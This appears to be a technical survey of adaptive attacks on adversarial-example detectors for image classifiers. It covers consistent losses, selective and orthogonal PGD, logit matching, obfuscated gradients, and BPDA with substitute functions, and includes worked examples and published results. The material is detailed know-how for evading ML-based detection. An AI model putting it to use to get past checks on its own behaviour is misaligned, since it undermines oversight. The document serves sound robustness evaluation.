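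In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed weight of 0.1 to test detectors for models that match pictures with text. The detectors use a picture's position relative to natural pictures in the model's internal representation. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial example a more suspicious score than a random natural picture, so 50% is no better than guessing. For a detector based on the distance to the nearest neighbours, the attack lowered the AUC from 99.75% to 51.38% on one model and from 99.99% to 67.82% on another. For this version, the results contradict the paper's conclusion that its detectors remain reliable.

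A second version, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, did better, with AUCs mostly between 70% and 95%. Oddly, in all four tests of an attack on the models' combined picture-and-text representation, the AUC rose when the attack took the detector into account, in one case from 74% to 90%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a warning sign if an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, since the attacker could always have used the simpler attack. The increase could be due to a poor choice of weight, or to the detector comparing each picture with fewer natural pictures in the adaptive tests.

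### Losses whose optimum is a successful attack

A good weight does not help if the loss measures the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues say a loss should be consistent, meaning that its optimum is a successful attack. Otherwise, even a perfect optimiser may return an image that the system handles correctly.

Their main example is a defence by Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. The defence combines an ordinary classifier with one detector for each class. The "truck" detector learns to give high scores to natural pictures of trucks and low scores to pictures of other things, even after PGD has altered them to raise its score. When the classifier outputs "truck", the system uses only the truck detector and rejects the picture if the score is below a threshold.

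Yin and colleagues tested the defence with their own adaptive attacks and reported that evading it took a mean L2 distortion of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for Feinman's dropout detector. They first tried the extra-class construction, but the search got stuck. The highest logit among the wrong classes kept changing sign while the detectors continued to reject the image. The search probably got stuck because the construction works as intended only while the top logit is positive.

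They then switched to a loss with two stages. While the classifier was right, the attack used the margin loss. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. But the system may not use that detector. Suppose the original picture shows a cat, the classifier now outputs "truck", and the threshold is 0. If the truck detector's score is −4 and the dog detector's is −1, the attack raises the dog detector's score. It may raise that score to 3 and still fail, because the truck detector rejects the picture.

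An obvious repair is to raise the score of whichever class the classifier currently outputs. Tramèr and colleagues decided against it because the classifier's answer might change from "truck" to "dog" during the search, and the work on the truck detector would then be lost. They fixed a target class t in advance instead and used this rule:

- while Zₜ(x′) − maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) is below a small constant κ, increase it;
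- otherwise, increase hₜ(x′), the score of the target class's detector.

The constant gives the target class a small lead, so the next change to the picture does not immediately undo the misclassification. A larger lead would not help, because this system doesn't check how confident the classifier is. The attack ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and kept the best result.

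Robust accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that the system either labels correctly or rejects. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the new loss reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The models, the distortion limit and the basic PGD method did not change.

Yin and colleagues also proposed a version without a separate classifier, which outputs the class whose detector gives the highest score. Their attack on it raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising that score doesn't guarantee a different answer, even with unlimited distortion, because the attack can raise every detector's score by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues first raised the target class's score relative to the others, then raised it further to pass the detection threshold. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

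Neither version's robustness fell to zero. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered it by only about one more percentage point, and the defence is simple enough that a hidden problem with its gradients is unlikely. Tramèr and colleagues therefore think their figures are close to the defence's true robustness, though they cannot prove it.

### Updating against one model at a time

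The two-stage losses above have no λ, because they work on only one model at each step. Bryniarski and colleagues turned this into a general method, selective projected gradient descent. At every step, the attacker checks whether the classifier outputs the target class. If not, the step follows the gradient of the classifier loss; if so, it follows the gradient of the detector loss. The attacker then brings the picture back within the allowed distortion. The relative size of the two gradients no longer matters, because the attack never adds them. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's two-phase search, which switches phases only once, this method can switch back and forth as often as necessary.

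When the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, switching between them is inefficient because each step may undo much of the progress made by the one before. In the two-pixel example, a step along a = (2, 1) lowers the classifier loss by 5 but raises the detector loss by 3. The next step, along b, does the reverse.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other model. If the current step is against the classifier, the attacker computes

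d = ∇L_f − ( (∇L_f · ∇L_g) / ‖∇L_g‖² ) · ∇L_g

and moves the picture against d, which lowers the classifier loss. The subtracted term is the component of the classifier's gradient along the detector's gradient. What remains is perpendicular to the detector's gradient, so a small step leaves the detector loss almost unchanged. For a step against the detector, the two gradients swap places. (The formula printed in the paper has them the wrong way round under the usual notation, but the text describes this version.)

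In the example, a · b is −3 and the squared length of b is 5, so the component of a along b is −0.6 times b, or (1.2, −0.6). Subtracting it from a leaves (0.8, 1.6). A step along this direction lowers the classifier loss by 3.2 and does not change the detector loss.

The more strongly the gradients conflict, the less of the original gradient remains. At a cosine of −0.76, the median Yun and colleagues measured for recovery testing, about 65% of its length remains. At −0.99, only 14% remains, and if the gradients are exactly opposed, nothing does.

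Bryniarski and colleagues tested the two methods on four published detectors:

- **Honeypot** (Shan and colleagues) trains the classifier with hidden weaknesses that attacks are likely to find. The detector flags pictures that activate the network in the way those weaknesses do.
- **Dense Layer Analysis**, or DLA (Sperl and colleagues), trains a second network to recognise adversarial examples from activity inside the classifier.
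- **Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector**, or SID (Tian and colleagues), compares the classifier's answer with that of a second classifier that first transforms the picture.
- **SPAM** (Liu and colleagues) looks for unusual statistics in the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique from the search for messages hidden in images.

The first three detectors ran on CIFAR-10 and SPAM ran on ImageNet. All attacks were targeted, with random target classes. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector with an L-infinity limit of 0.01, at two false positive rates. The "original" column gives the success rate in each defence's own evaluation.

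| Detector | Original | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 50% | Selective, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% | 50.5% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 16.3% | 44.1% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 76.6% | 49.1% |
| SPAM | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 54% | not run |

With a limit of about 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. At a false positive rate of 50%, between 62% and 98% of the attacks still succeeded.

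The SPAM result has some qualifications. The detector rounds and counts pixel differences, so the attack needed a differentiable approximation of those steps. Bryniarski and colleagues also replaced the detector's final stage, originally an ensemble of simple classifiers, with a small neural network. They ran only the orthogonal attack because the detector could process just one image per second.

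The orthogonal attack did much better than the selective attack against Honeypot and SID at the stricter setting, but the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often against DLA. The paper does not explain why. It warns against using the attack on new defences without first understanding how those defences work.

The results of Yun and colleagues support that warning. At a false positive rate of 5% and a perturbation limit of 8/255, orthogonal PGD left their detector with a robust accuracy of 33.7%. A weighted sum, with BPDA for the parts of the detector that would have blocked the gradient, reduced it to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on λ. At a false positive rate of 50%, robust accuracy was 80.8% under orthogonal PGD and between 68.5% and 74.8% under the weighted sum. The weighted sum was strongest on average at λ = 1, the largest of the three values they tried, so a larger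 λ might have lowered robust accuracy further.

### Matching the logits of a natural picture

An attacker can sometimes avoid the conflict between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector by choosing a goal that does both. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector that is vulnerable to this. The detector adds random noise to a picture many times and measures how the logits change. Roth and colleagues had observed that noise partly undoes the effect of an adversarial change, raising the original class's logit relative to the adversarial class's. They reported detecting 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate below 1%, and concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

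If y is the class that the classifier outputs and i is another class, the detector's score is

Δ(x) = ( Z_y(x) − Zᵢ(x) ) − E[ Z_y(x + δ) − Zᵢ(x + δ) ]

where δ is the noise and E is the average over many random draws. The first part is the lead of class y without noise, and the second is its average lead with noise. The score is therefore the amount of lead that noise takes away. The detector rejects the picture if this loss is too large for any class i. (The full method also rescales the scores, which makes no difference to the argument.)

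The table uses invented numbers for pictures that the classifier labels "truck". In the adversarial examples, the original class is "cat". The detector rejects a picture if noise reduces the lead by more than 3.

| Picture | Lead of truck over cat | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural truck | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attack that maximises confidence | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Attack that minimises distortion | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
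| Confident attack, averaged over noise | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Attack that imitates a natural truck | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Adding noise exposes both PGD and the original Carlini–Wagner attack with κ at 0, but for opposite reasons. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong class until that class has an unusually large lead, and noise then removes much of it. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so the picture ends up just across the boundary between the two classes, and a little noise often pushes it back.

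Roth and colleagues tested an attack that averages PGD's loss over the noise, which is a form of EOT. This makes the wrong answer more robust to noise, but it doesn't stop the wrong class's lead over the others from also growing when no noise is added. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a successful attack needs an image whose classification is about as robust to noise as a natural image's and no more confident.

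They got this by copying the logits of a natural picture. The attacker picks any natural picture xₜ of the target class and uses PGD to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

If the match is close, the classifier outputs the target class with ordinary confidence. The objective has no detector term and no λ. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the pictures with one source of noise and 10% with ten. It did worse with ten because each extra test can also reject natural pictures, so the thresholds have to be more lenient to keep the false positive rate the same.

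A picture with matching logits may still behave abnormally under noise, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching objective over random noise. Detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false positive rate on natural pictures. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, but this was not enough because their loss still rewarded extreme confidence.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) presents a very similar attack, found independently. It matches the average logits of all natural pictures in the target class, both with and without noise, rather than those of a single picture. At a 5% false positive rate and one of the tested noise levels, the detector caught 99.9% of attacks that used the margin loss, 48.8% of those that averaged that loss over noise, and 2.2% of those that matched the logits.

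They then trained a neural network to recognise the new attack from the same logits. It caught 62.7% of the matching attacks. When they added the network's loss to the objective, with a weight of 0.75 against 0.25 for the matching term, it caught only 1.7%. Another 25 rounds of training against fresh adaptive attacks raised this to 2.9%. A fixed weighted sum worked well here, probably because the two terms favoured similar images. A picture with the logits of a natural truck is already fairly close to what a logit-based detector classifies as normal.

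Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly against adversarially trained classifiers, because earlier research had found it hard to make such a network produce the logits of a picture from another class. Matching one layer can also leave the attack detectable in others. When Kaya and colleagues matched natural pictures only in the last inner layer, a detector that examined that layer caught 1% of sets of 100 pictures, but tests on most earlier layers caught between 80% and 100%. When they matched all the layers together, detection was between 0% and 3% at every layer, and 97% of the pictures still fooled the classifier.

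## Why sign, threshold and counting steps give no usable gradient

PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both need a detector score that changes slightly when the picture changes slightly. Many detectors contain a step whose output stays the same until its input crosses some value, and then jumps. The gradient of such a step is zero where the output is constant and undefined at the jump, so these attacks have no gradient to follow.

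### Flat stretches and jumps

Three functions cause most of the trouble:

- sign(u) is −1 if u is negative, 0 if u is 0, and 1 if u is positive.
- The step function H(u) is 1 if u is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Testing whether a feature exceeds 0.6 means computing H(feature − 0.6).
- round(u) is the whole number nearest to u.

The derivative of a function f at u is the value that the quotient (f(u + h) − f(u)) / h approaches as h shrinks to zero. For the step function at u = 0.2, any h smaller than 0.2 in size leaves the output at 1, so the quotient is 0. At u = 0, a positive h makes the quotient 1/h, which is 10 for an h of 0.1 and 1,000 for an h of 0.001. The quotient grows without limit as h shrinks, so the step function has no derivative there. Sign has no derivative at 0 either, and round has none halfway between two whole numbers. Everywhere else, all three derivatives are zero.

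Suppose a detector computes a feature u from the picture x, applies a step to get s = H(u), and computes the loss L from s. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂s · ds/du · ∂u/∂x

If the first factor is 5 and one entry of the last is 3, that entry of the gradient is 5 · 0 · 3 = 0. The layers that compute u may be smooth, but their derivatives are still multiplied by zero. If L also depends on x by a route that avoids the step, the zero doesn't affect the gradient along that route.

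A processing step can block the gradient while hardly changing what a model does. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a staircase function, h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, which rounds x up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, its graph between 0 and 1 looks like a straight line unless you zoom in far enough to see the flat stairs. Placed in front of a classifier, the function reduces the input to 8-bit precision and makes the gradient zero at almost every point.

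Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that attackers who estimate the gradient by comparing two forward passes can run into the same problem. If the two inputs to this staircase are 0.0001 apart, they usually land on the same stair, and the estimated slope is 0. About one time in 40, they land on either side of a jump, and the estimate is 39. If they are 0.1 apart, the estimate is 0.98 or 1.02, close to the staircase's overall slope of 1.

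### Zeros without an error message

Software seldom warns the attacker that these steps give no usable gradient. PyTorch, a common neural-network library, uses a table of derivatives called *derivatives.yaml*. Debian's copy gives zero as the derivative of sign, round, floor and ceil, even at the jumps, where no derivative exists. It marks the result of counting nonzero entries as non-differentiable, so the backward pass treats the count as a constant. An instruction that picks one of two values according to a condition passes the gradient to the chosen value but never to the condition.

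An attack on a detector usually adds the detector penalty to a classifier loss. If the penalty has no differentiable link to the input, PyTorch returns the gradient of the classifier loss alone. It raises an error only if the whole objective has no such link. The attack therefore runs as though the detector did not exist, and produces a picture that fools the classifier but that the detector flags. A researcher who sees only the result may conclude that the detector has withstood an adaptive attack.

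If a step blocks the classifier's gradient as well as the detector's, the search doesn't move. PGD adds α · sign(0), which is 0. In the Carlini–Wagner objective, only the distortion term still has a gradient, and that term is smallest at the original image.

### A detector that counts

Consider a detector whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1. It computes three features, x, 2x and x², and counts how many exceed their thresholds of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.64:

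N(x) = H(x − 0.6) + H(2x − 0.6) + H(x² − 0.64)

The detector flags the input if the count is 2 or more.

| x | Features above threshold | Count | Derivative of the count | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.3 | none | 0 | does not exist | no |
| 0.5 | 2x | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.6 | 2x | 1 | does not exist | no |
| 0.61 | x, 2x | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 0.79 | x, 2x | 2 | 0 | yes |
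| 0.9 | x, 2x, x² | 3 | 0 | yes |

When x is 0.61, an attacker needs to reduce it by only 0.01 to get past the detector. The count and its derivative are the same when x is 0.79, even though the attacker then needs to reduce it by 0.19. The features have slopes of 1, 2 and 2x, all of which correctly indicate that reducing x helps, but the chain rule multiplies each slope by zero.

### Thresholds at the end and thresholds inside

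A detector's final threshold does not hinder an attacker who knows the detector, because the attacker can leave out the threshold and optimize the score directly. Carlini and Wagner did this with Feinman's density detector.

Without its final threshold, the counting detector outputs the count, which is still flat because the other three thresholds are inside the score. To get a gradient, the attacker must also handle those three, for example with BPDA.

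A final threshold hinders attackers who can only send queries. Carlini and colleagues note that some gradient-free attacks need the model's confidence values and can work poorly when the output is thresholded. Other attacks need only the final decision, but they take many more queries.

Classifiers can have internal thresholds too. For example, thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each brightness value with the results of a series of threshold tests. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. A brightness of 0.69 gives the same code, so the network receives the same input for both values.

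### Kinks and saturation

Many networks use the function ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which also has no derivative at 0. Its graph has a kink at that point: the slope changes from 0 to 1, but the value does not jump. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the software uses the smallest of the slopes that fit at such a kink, which for ReLU is 0. This choice rarely matters, because an input seldom lands exactly on the kink and the slope is 1 everywhere to the right of it. The margin loss and the hinge penalty also have kinks, and gradient descent still works with both.

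How useful a function's gradient is to an attacker depends on how much of the function is flat. A reply in *Torch.round() gradient*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, compares rounding with clamping, which limits a number to a fixed range. Both are differentiable almost everywhere, but the slope of rounding is zero wherever it is differentiable. Clamping has a slope of 1 inside the range, so it is useful as long as enough inputs fall there.

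Removing the jumps does not necessarily make the gradient usable. Goodfellow also describes a staircase with short ramps in place of the jumps. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a stair's width, the function is continuous, but its derivative is still zero at 80% of points. Narrower ramps can bring that share arbitrarily close to 100%.

Even a smooth function can lose its gradient to rounding. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), has the derivative σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is about 0.000000002 at u = 20. In single-precision arithmetic, however, σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is 0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports such zero gradients in classifiers for voting data, which after training often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. Defensive distillation had the same weakness, and in both cases a different loss restored the gradient.

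### Neighbours, medians and attack steps

Some detectors compare a picture with its nearest neighbours among natural pictures. The distance to a given neighbour is differentiable, but the choice of neighbours is not. The gradient therefore shows how to approach the current neighbours, but not any others.

Suppose four natural pictures lie along a line at positions 0, 3, 8 and 8.2. The score is the mean distance to the two nearest, and the detector flags anything above 1. A picture at 3.5 scores 2, and following the gradient to lower the score moves it left. The score falls to 1.5 at position 3 and stays there all the way to 0, so the detector still flags the picture. Moving right would eventually lower the score to 0.1, at position 8.1, but it raises the score at first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports this problem in a detector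 based on neighbour distances, where adding a detector loss had not produced a successful attack.

If a detector takes the median of 1,001 features, one backward pass gives a nonzero derivative only for the middle one (unless several are tied). If the features are spaced 0.01 apart, lowering the middle one by 1 makes the next one down the new median, so the median falls by only 0.01. The attacker then needs a new gradient to find out which feature to change next.

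A detector can also run its own attack on each picture and count the steps until the classifier's answer changes. The count does not measure how close the attack came on the step before, so two pictures that both change class on step 5 get the same score, even if one almost changed on step 4 and the other was still far from changing. The detector's attack may add further obstacles to a usable gradient, such as the sign function in every PGD step.

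### Three types of obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking is any state in which a model's gradients do not help an attacker although adversarial examples exist. A network can learn it in training, for instance by developing gradients that point in unhelpful directions. Athalye and his co-authors use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from how a defence is built. They distinguish three types:

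- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The cause may be a non-differentiable step or numerical trouble, but also differentiable operations whose gradient does not lead to a better attack. Signs, thresholds and counts belong here, and so does the choice of neighbours.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence. Xie and colleagues, for example, resize and pad each picture at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random size may be a poor guide to the next.
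- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that feeds a network's output back into it many times. If each of 50 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.5, less than a trillionth of a percent of it remains. If each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows more than 600 million times.

A defence can have more than one type of gradient problem. Guo and colleagues rebuild each picture from small patches of natural images before classifying it, a process that is both random and non-differentiable. The detector that counts attack steps could have all three types if its inner attack is long and starts from a random point.

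Each type of obfuscated gradient calls for a different remedy. BPDA handles shattered gradients, EOT handles stochastic ones, and a change of variable handles vanishing or exploding ones. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

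### Adversarial examples without gradients

An attack's success depends only on the distortion and on the outputs of the classifier and the detector, not on any derivative. Adversarial examples therefore still exist when the gradient is missing, though the attacker loses one way of searching for them. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that masking can defeat optimisation attacks without shrinking the space of adversarial changes.

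Goodfellow's staircase function with 255 stairs leaves 8-bit images unchanged, because every brightness value in them is already a multiple of 1/255. The classifier therefore gives the same answer for these images with or without the staircase. An attacker can remove the staircase, run the Carlini–Wagner attack with its final rounding stage, and put the staircase back. Every adversarial example still works, even though the protected model has a gradient of zero.

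Coarser rounding blocks the gradient and can also change which pictures are adversarial. It may erase a small change to one pixel and enlarge a change to another. Weng and colleagues tested the overall effect with CLEVER, a score that uses the size of a classifier's gradients near a picture to estimate the smallest distortion that could fool it. Goodfellow had shown that a staircase function can make CLEVER rate a fragile model as highly robust, so Weng and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradient. On ImageNet pictures, reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score by between 22% and 28%, depending on the target class. JPEG compression lowered it by about 20%. CLEVER gives only an estimate, but neither step appears to have made the classifier harder to fool.

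Thermometer encoding gave a similar result under direct attack. Buckman and colleagues tested their network with an attack designed for the encoded values, and it still classified 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with an L-infinity limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0% with BPDA. With about half the distortion, accuracy was 1%, no better than for an ordinary network.

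Adversarial examples are certain to exist if the distortion limit is large enough. For example, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into the same plain grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by guessing. An attack that fails at such a limit has therefore missed examples that exist. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies this reasoning to defences that compress a picture before classifying it. All but one failed against 400 steps of PGD with a high limit, and the paper attributes that one's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

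## Backward pass differentiable approximation: exact forward, approximate backward

BPDA gives an attacker a usable gradient for a step that has none. On the forward pass, the software computes the real function, including its jumps. On the backward pass, it uses the derivative of a similar smooth function, called the substitute function. The result often points in a useful direction, even though it is not the true gradient of the attacker's loss. PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack can use it like any other gradient.

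### From training networks to attacking them

The method began as a way to train networks whose units output only 0 or 1. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) trace it to the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s. (This Yin is not the one who proposed the defence with one detector per class.) The perceptron's learning rule treats the output threshold as if it were the identity function, whose derivative is 1. In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton extended the idea to networks with several layers.

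Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named this the straight-through estimator. They wanted to save computation by switching off parts of a network, which requires gates that output exactly 0 or 1. Each gate opened at random, with a probability given by a sigmoid. The estimator copied the gradient at the gate's output straight to its input on the backward pass. This gave a test error of 1.39% on MNIST, the lowest of the seven designs they compared. Multiplying the copied gradient by the sigmoid's derivative worked less well, although it looks more principled.

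Bengio and his co-authors describe the estimator as clearly biased, meaning that its average differs from the true gradient. It has the right sign for a single layer of gates, but they don't guarantee this for more layers. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the estimator from linear approximations of the loss and of the probability that a unit switches on, so it should be most accurate where both are nearly linear.

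The term "straight-through estimator" has more than one meaning. Yin and colleagues use it for any substitute gradient in the backward pass, while *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses it only for an estimator for random 0-or-1 units. In attacks on defences, it usually means using the identity function as the substitute in the backward pass.

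### The identity case

Athalye and colleagues brought the idea to adversarial examples in 2018. Many defences clean a picture with a preprocessor g before passing it to a classifier f. The cleaned picture has to stay close to the original, or the classifier would do badly on natural pictures. If g(x) ≈ x, the derivative of g should behave roughly like that of the identity, so the attacker can use

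∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current picture x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and uses it to change the uncleaned picture. Suppose g rounds to the nearest tenth and f(y) = y². At x̂ = 0.34, the cleaned value is 0.3, so the approximate gradient is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, while the true gradient is 0.

The identity is also useful when g has a gradient that takes a lot of computation. Some recent defences clean pictures with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it over many steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) tests its defence with BPDA, treating the whole cleaning process as the identity, because computing the full gradient through such a model takes a lot of time and memory.

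The attacker doesn't need a formula for g, as long as there is a way to run it. In Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, the forward pass included printing the picture on a laser printer and photographing the printout with a phone. The experiment used six ImageNet pictures and 113 printouts, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. After ordinary PGD, the classifier got none of the six pictures right on screen, but it got three right after printing. After PGD with BPDA, it got none right after printing but three right in digital form, because the attack had optimised the printed version.

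Xu and colleagues argue that the identity always gives the gradient the right sign here, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photo. PGD with an L-infinity limit uses only the sign, so errors in the gradient's size don't affect the attack. The argument holds if each pixel of the photo depends only on the matching pixel of the file, which isn't the case when the photo is blurred or the crop is slightly misaligned.

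### The general rule

The identity is a poor match for many steps inside a network or detector. The general method works for any layer fᵢ without a useful derivative. The attacker finds a differentiable function g that resembles fᵢ, runs fᵢ on the forward pass, and uses the derivative of g on the backward pass. With PGD, the attack looks like this:

```
x' = x
repeat:
    h = output of the layers before f_i, given x'
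    s = f_i(h)                      # the real function
    L = loss computed from s by the remaining layers
    v = dL/ds                       # exact
    u = v * g'(h)                   # the substitute's derivative
    d = u * dh/dx'                  # exact
    x' = project(x' - step * sign(d))
until the real classifier is fooled and the real detector accepts x'
```

Only one factor in the chain rule changes. A programmer can get the same effect by replacing the layer with

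g(h) + stop( fᵢ(h) − g(h) )

where "stop" tells the software to treat a value as a constant. On the forward pass the two copies of g cancel and leave fᵢ(h). On the backward pass the bracket has a derivative of zero, which leaves g′(h). Xu and colleagues use this formula with the identity as g. The attack library described by Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, includes a wrapper that does the same job, given either g or its derivative.

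Carlini and colleagues suggest writing a differentiable version of a non-differentiable layer where possible, and mention BPDA for other cases.

### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 before the attack. The classifier misclassifies the input once x₁ reaches 1, and the margin loss is max(1 − x₁, 0). The detector flags the input by outputting q = 1 if x₁ − x₂ exceeds 0.5, and outputs q = 0 otherwise. The attacker adds a detector penalty of q²/2.

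An attack on the classifier alone ends at (1, 0), the nearest misclassified point. The detector flags it because x₁ − x₂ is 1. The margin loss is already zero and q is flat, so the true gradient of the whole objective is zero and the search is stuck.

By the chain rule, the penalty's gradient is q · (dq/du) · (1, −1), where u = x₁ − x₂. With the identity as the substitute, dq/du becomes 1 and the gradient becomes q(1, −1). The table shows the attack with steps of 0.1 times the total gradient.

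| Point | q | Gradient of margin loss | Gradient of penalty | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.4) |
| (1, 0.4) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
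| (1, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | stays |

At (1, 0.5) the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the input. The distance from the unaltered input has risen about 12%, from 1 to 1.118. No closer point fools both, since x₁ must be at least 1 and x₂ at least 0.5.

### Why the real function stays on the forward pass

The attack stops at (1, 0.5) because the real q is 0 there, which switches the penalty off. If the attacker had instead replaced the threshold with a sigmoid, σ(4(u − 0.5)), on both passes, the sigmoid would be 0.5 at (1, 0.5) and the penalty's gradient would be (0.5, −0.5). The search would then keep adding distortion after the attack had already succeeded.

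The form of the penalty matters for the same reason. Since q is always 0 or 1, a penalty of q would have the same minima as q²/2. But its derivative with respect to q is 1 whether or not the detector flags the input, so BPDA would give the penalty a gradient of (1, −1) everywhere. From (1, 0), the search would move to (0.9, 0.1), then (0.9, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3) and so on without end, and the classifier would be correct at every point after (1, 0).

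A real forward pass also gives the later layers the kind of input they were trained on. A network trained on zeros and ones may respond quite differently to 0.56, and its gradient there may be a poor guide to the real system. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence, PixelDefend, and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. If the substitute is the identity, using it on both passes removes the preprocessor, so the attack targets the unprotected classifier.

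BPDA has a cost. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

### Substitutes for sign

The attack uses only a substitute's slope, not its values. The table compares the slopes of four substitutes for the sign function at different distances from the jump. The clipped identity equals u between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Soft sign is u / (1 + |u|).

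| Substitute | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 2 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped identity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh | 1 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| Soft sign | 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

If a detector takes the signs of many features, these slopes set how much each feature influences the search. The identity treats a feature at 5 like one at 0.5, although the second is much easier to flip. The clipped identity ignores the feature at 5, which reduces distortion if the attack can succeed without flipping it but prevents the attack from succeeding otherwise. tanh also favors features near the jump. Soft sign does so less sharply and gives distant features some influence.

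### Substitutes for a threshold

For a threshold at 0, the usual substitute is the sigmoid σ(αv), where v is the distance above the threshold and α is the steepness. Its slope is α · σ(αv) · (1 − σ(αv)).

| Steepness α | Slope at v = 0 | Slope at v = 0.1 | Slope at v = 0.5 | Slope at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.0009 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

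A steeper sigmoid approximates the real threshold more closely, but its gradient vanishes at a shorter distance from the threshold. A steepness of 20 suits features within about 0.2 of the threshold but is nearly useless for a feature 0.5 away.

The sigmoid substitute is also exactly the average output of a detector that adds random noise with a logistic distribution to v before applying the threshold. Its slope is therefore the true gradient of that average, and a lower steepness corresponds to more noise. *A Principled Bayesian Framework* makes the same point for any substitute that is the cumulative distribution of some noise. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives a substitute in a related way, by comparing the threshold's output at two points on either side of the input and averaging over random distances between them.

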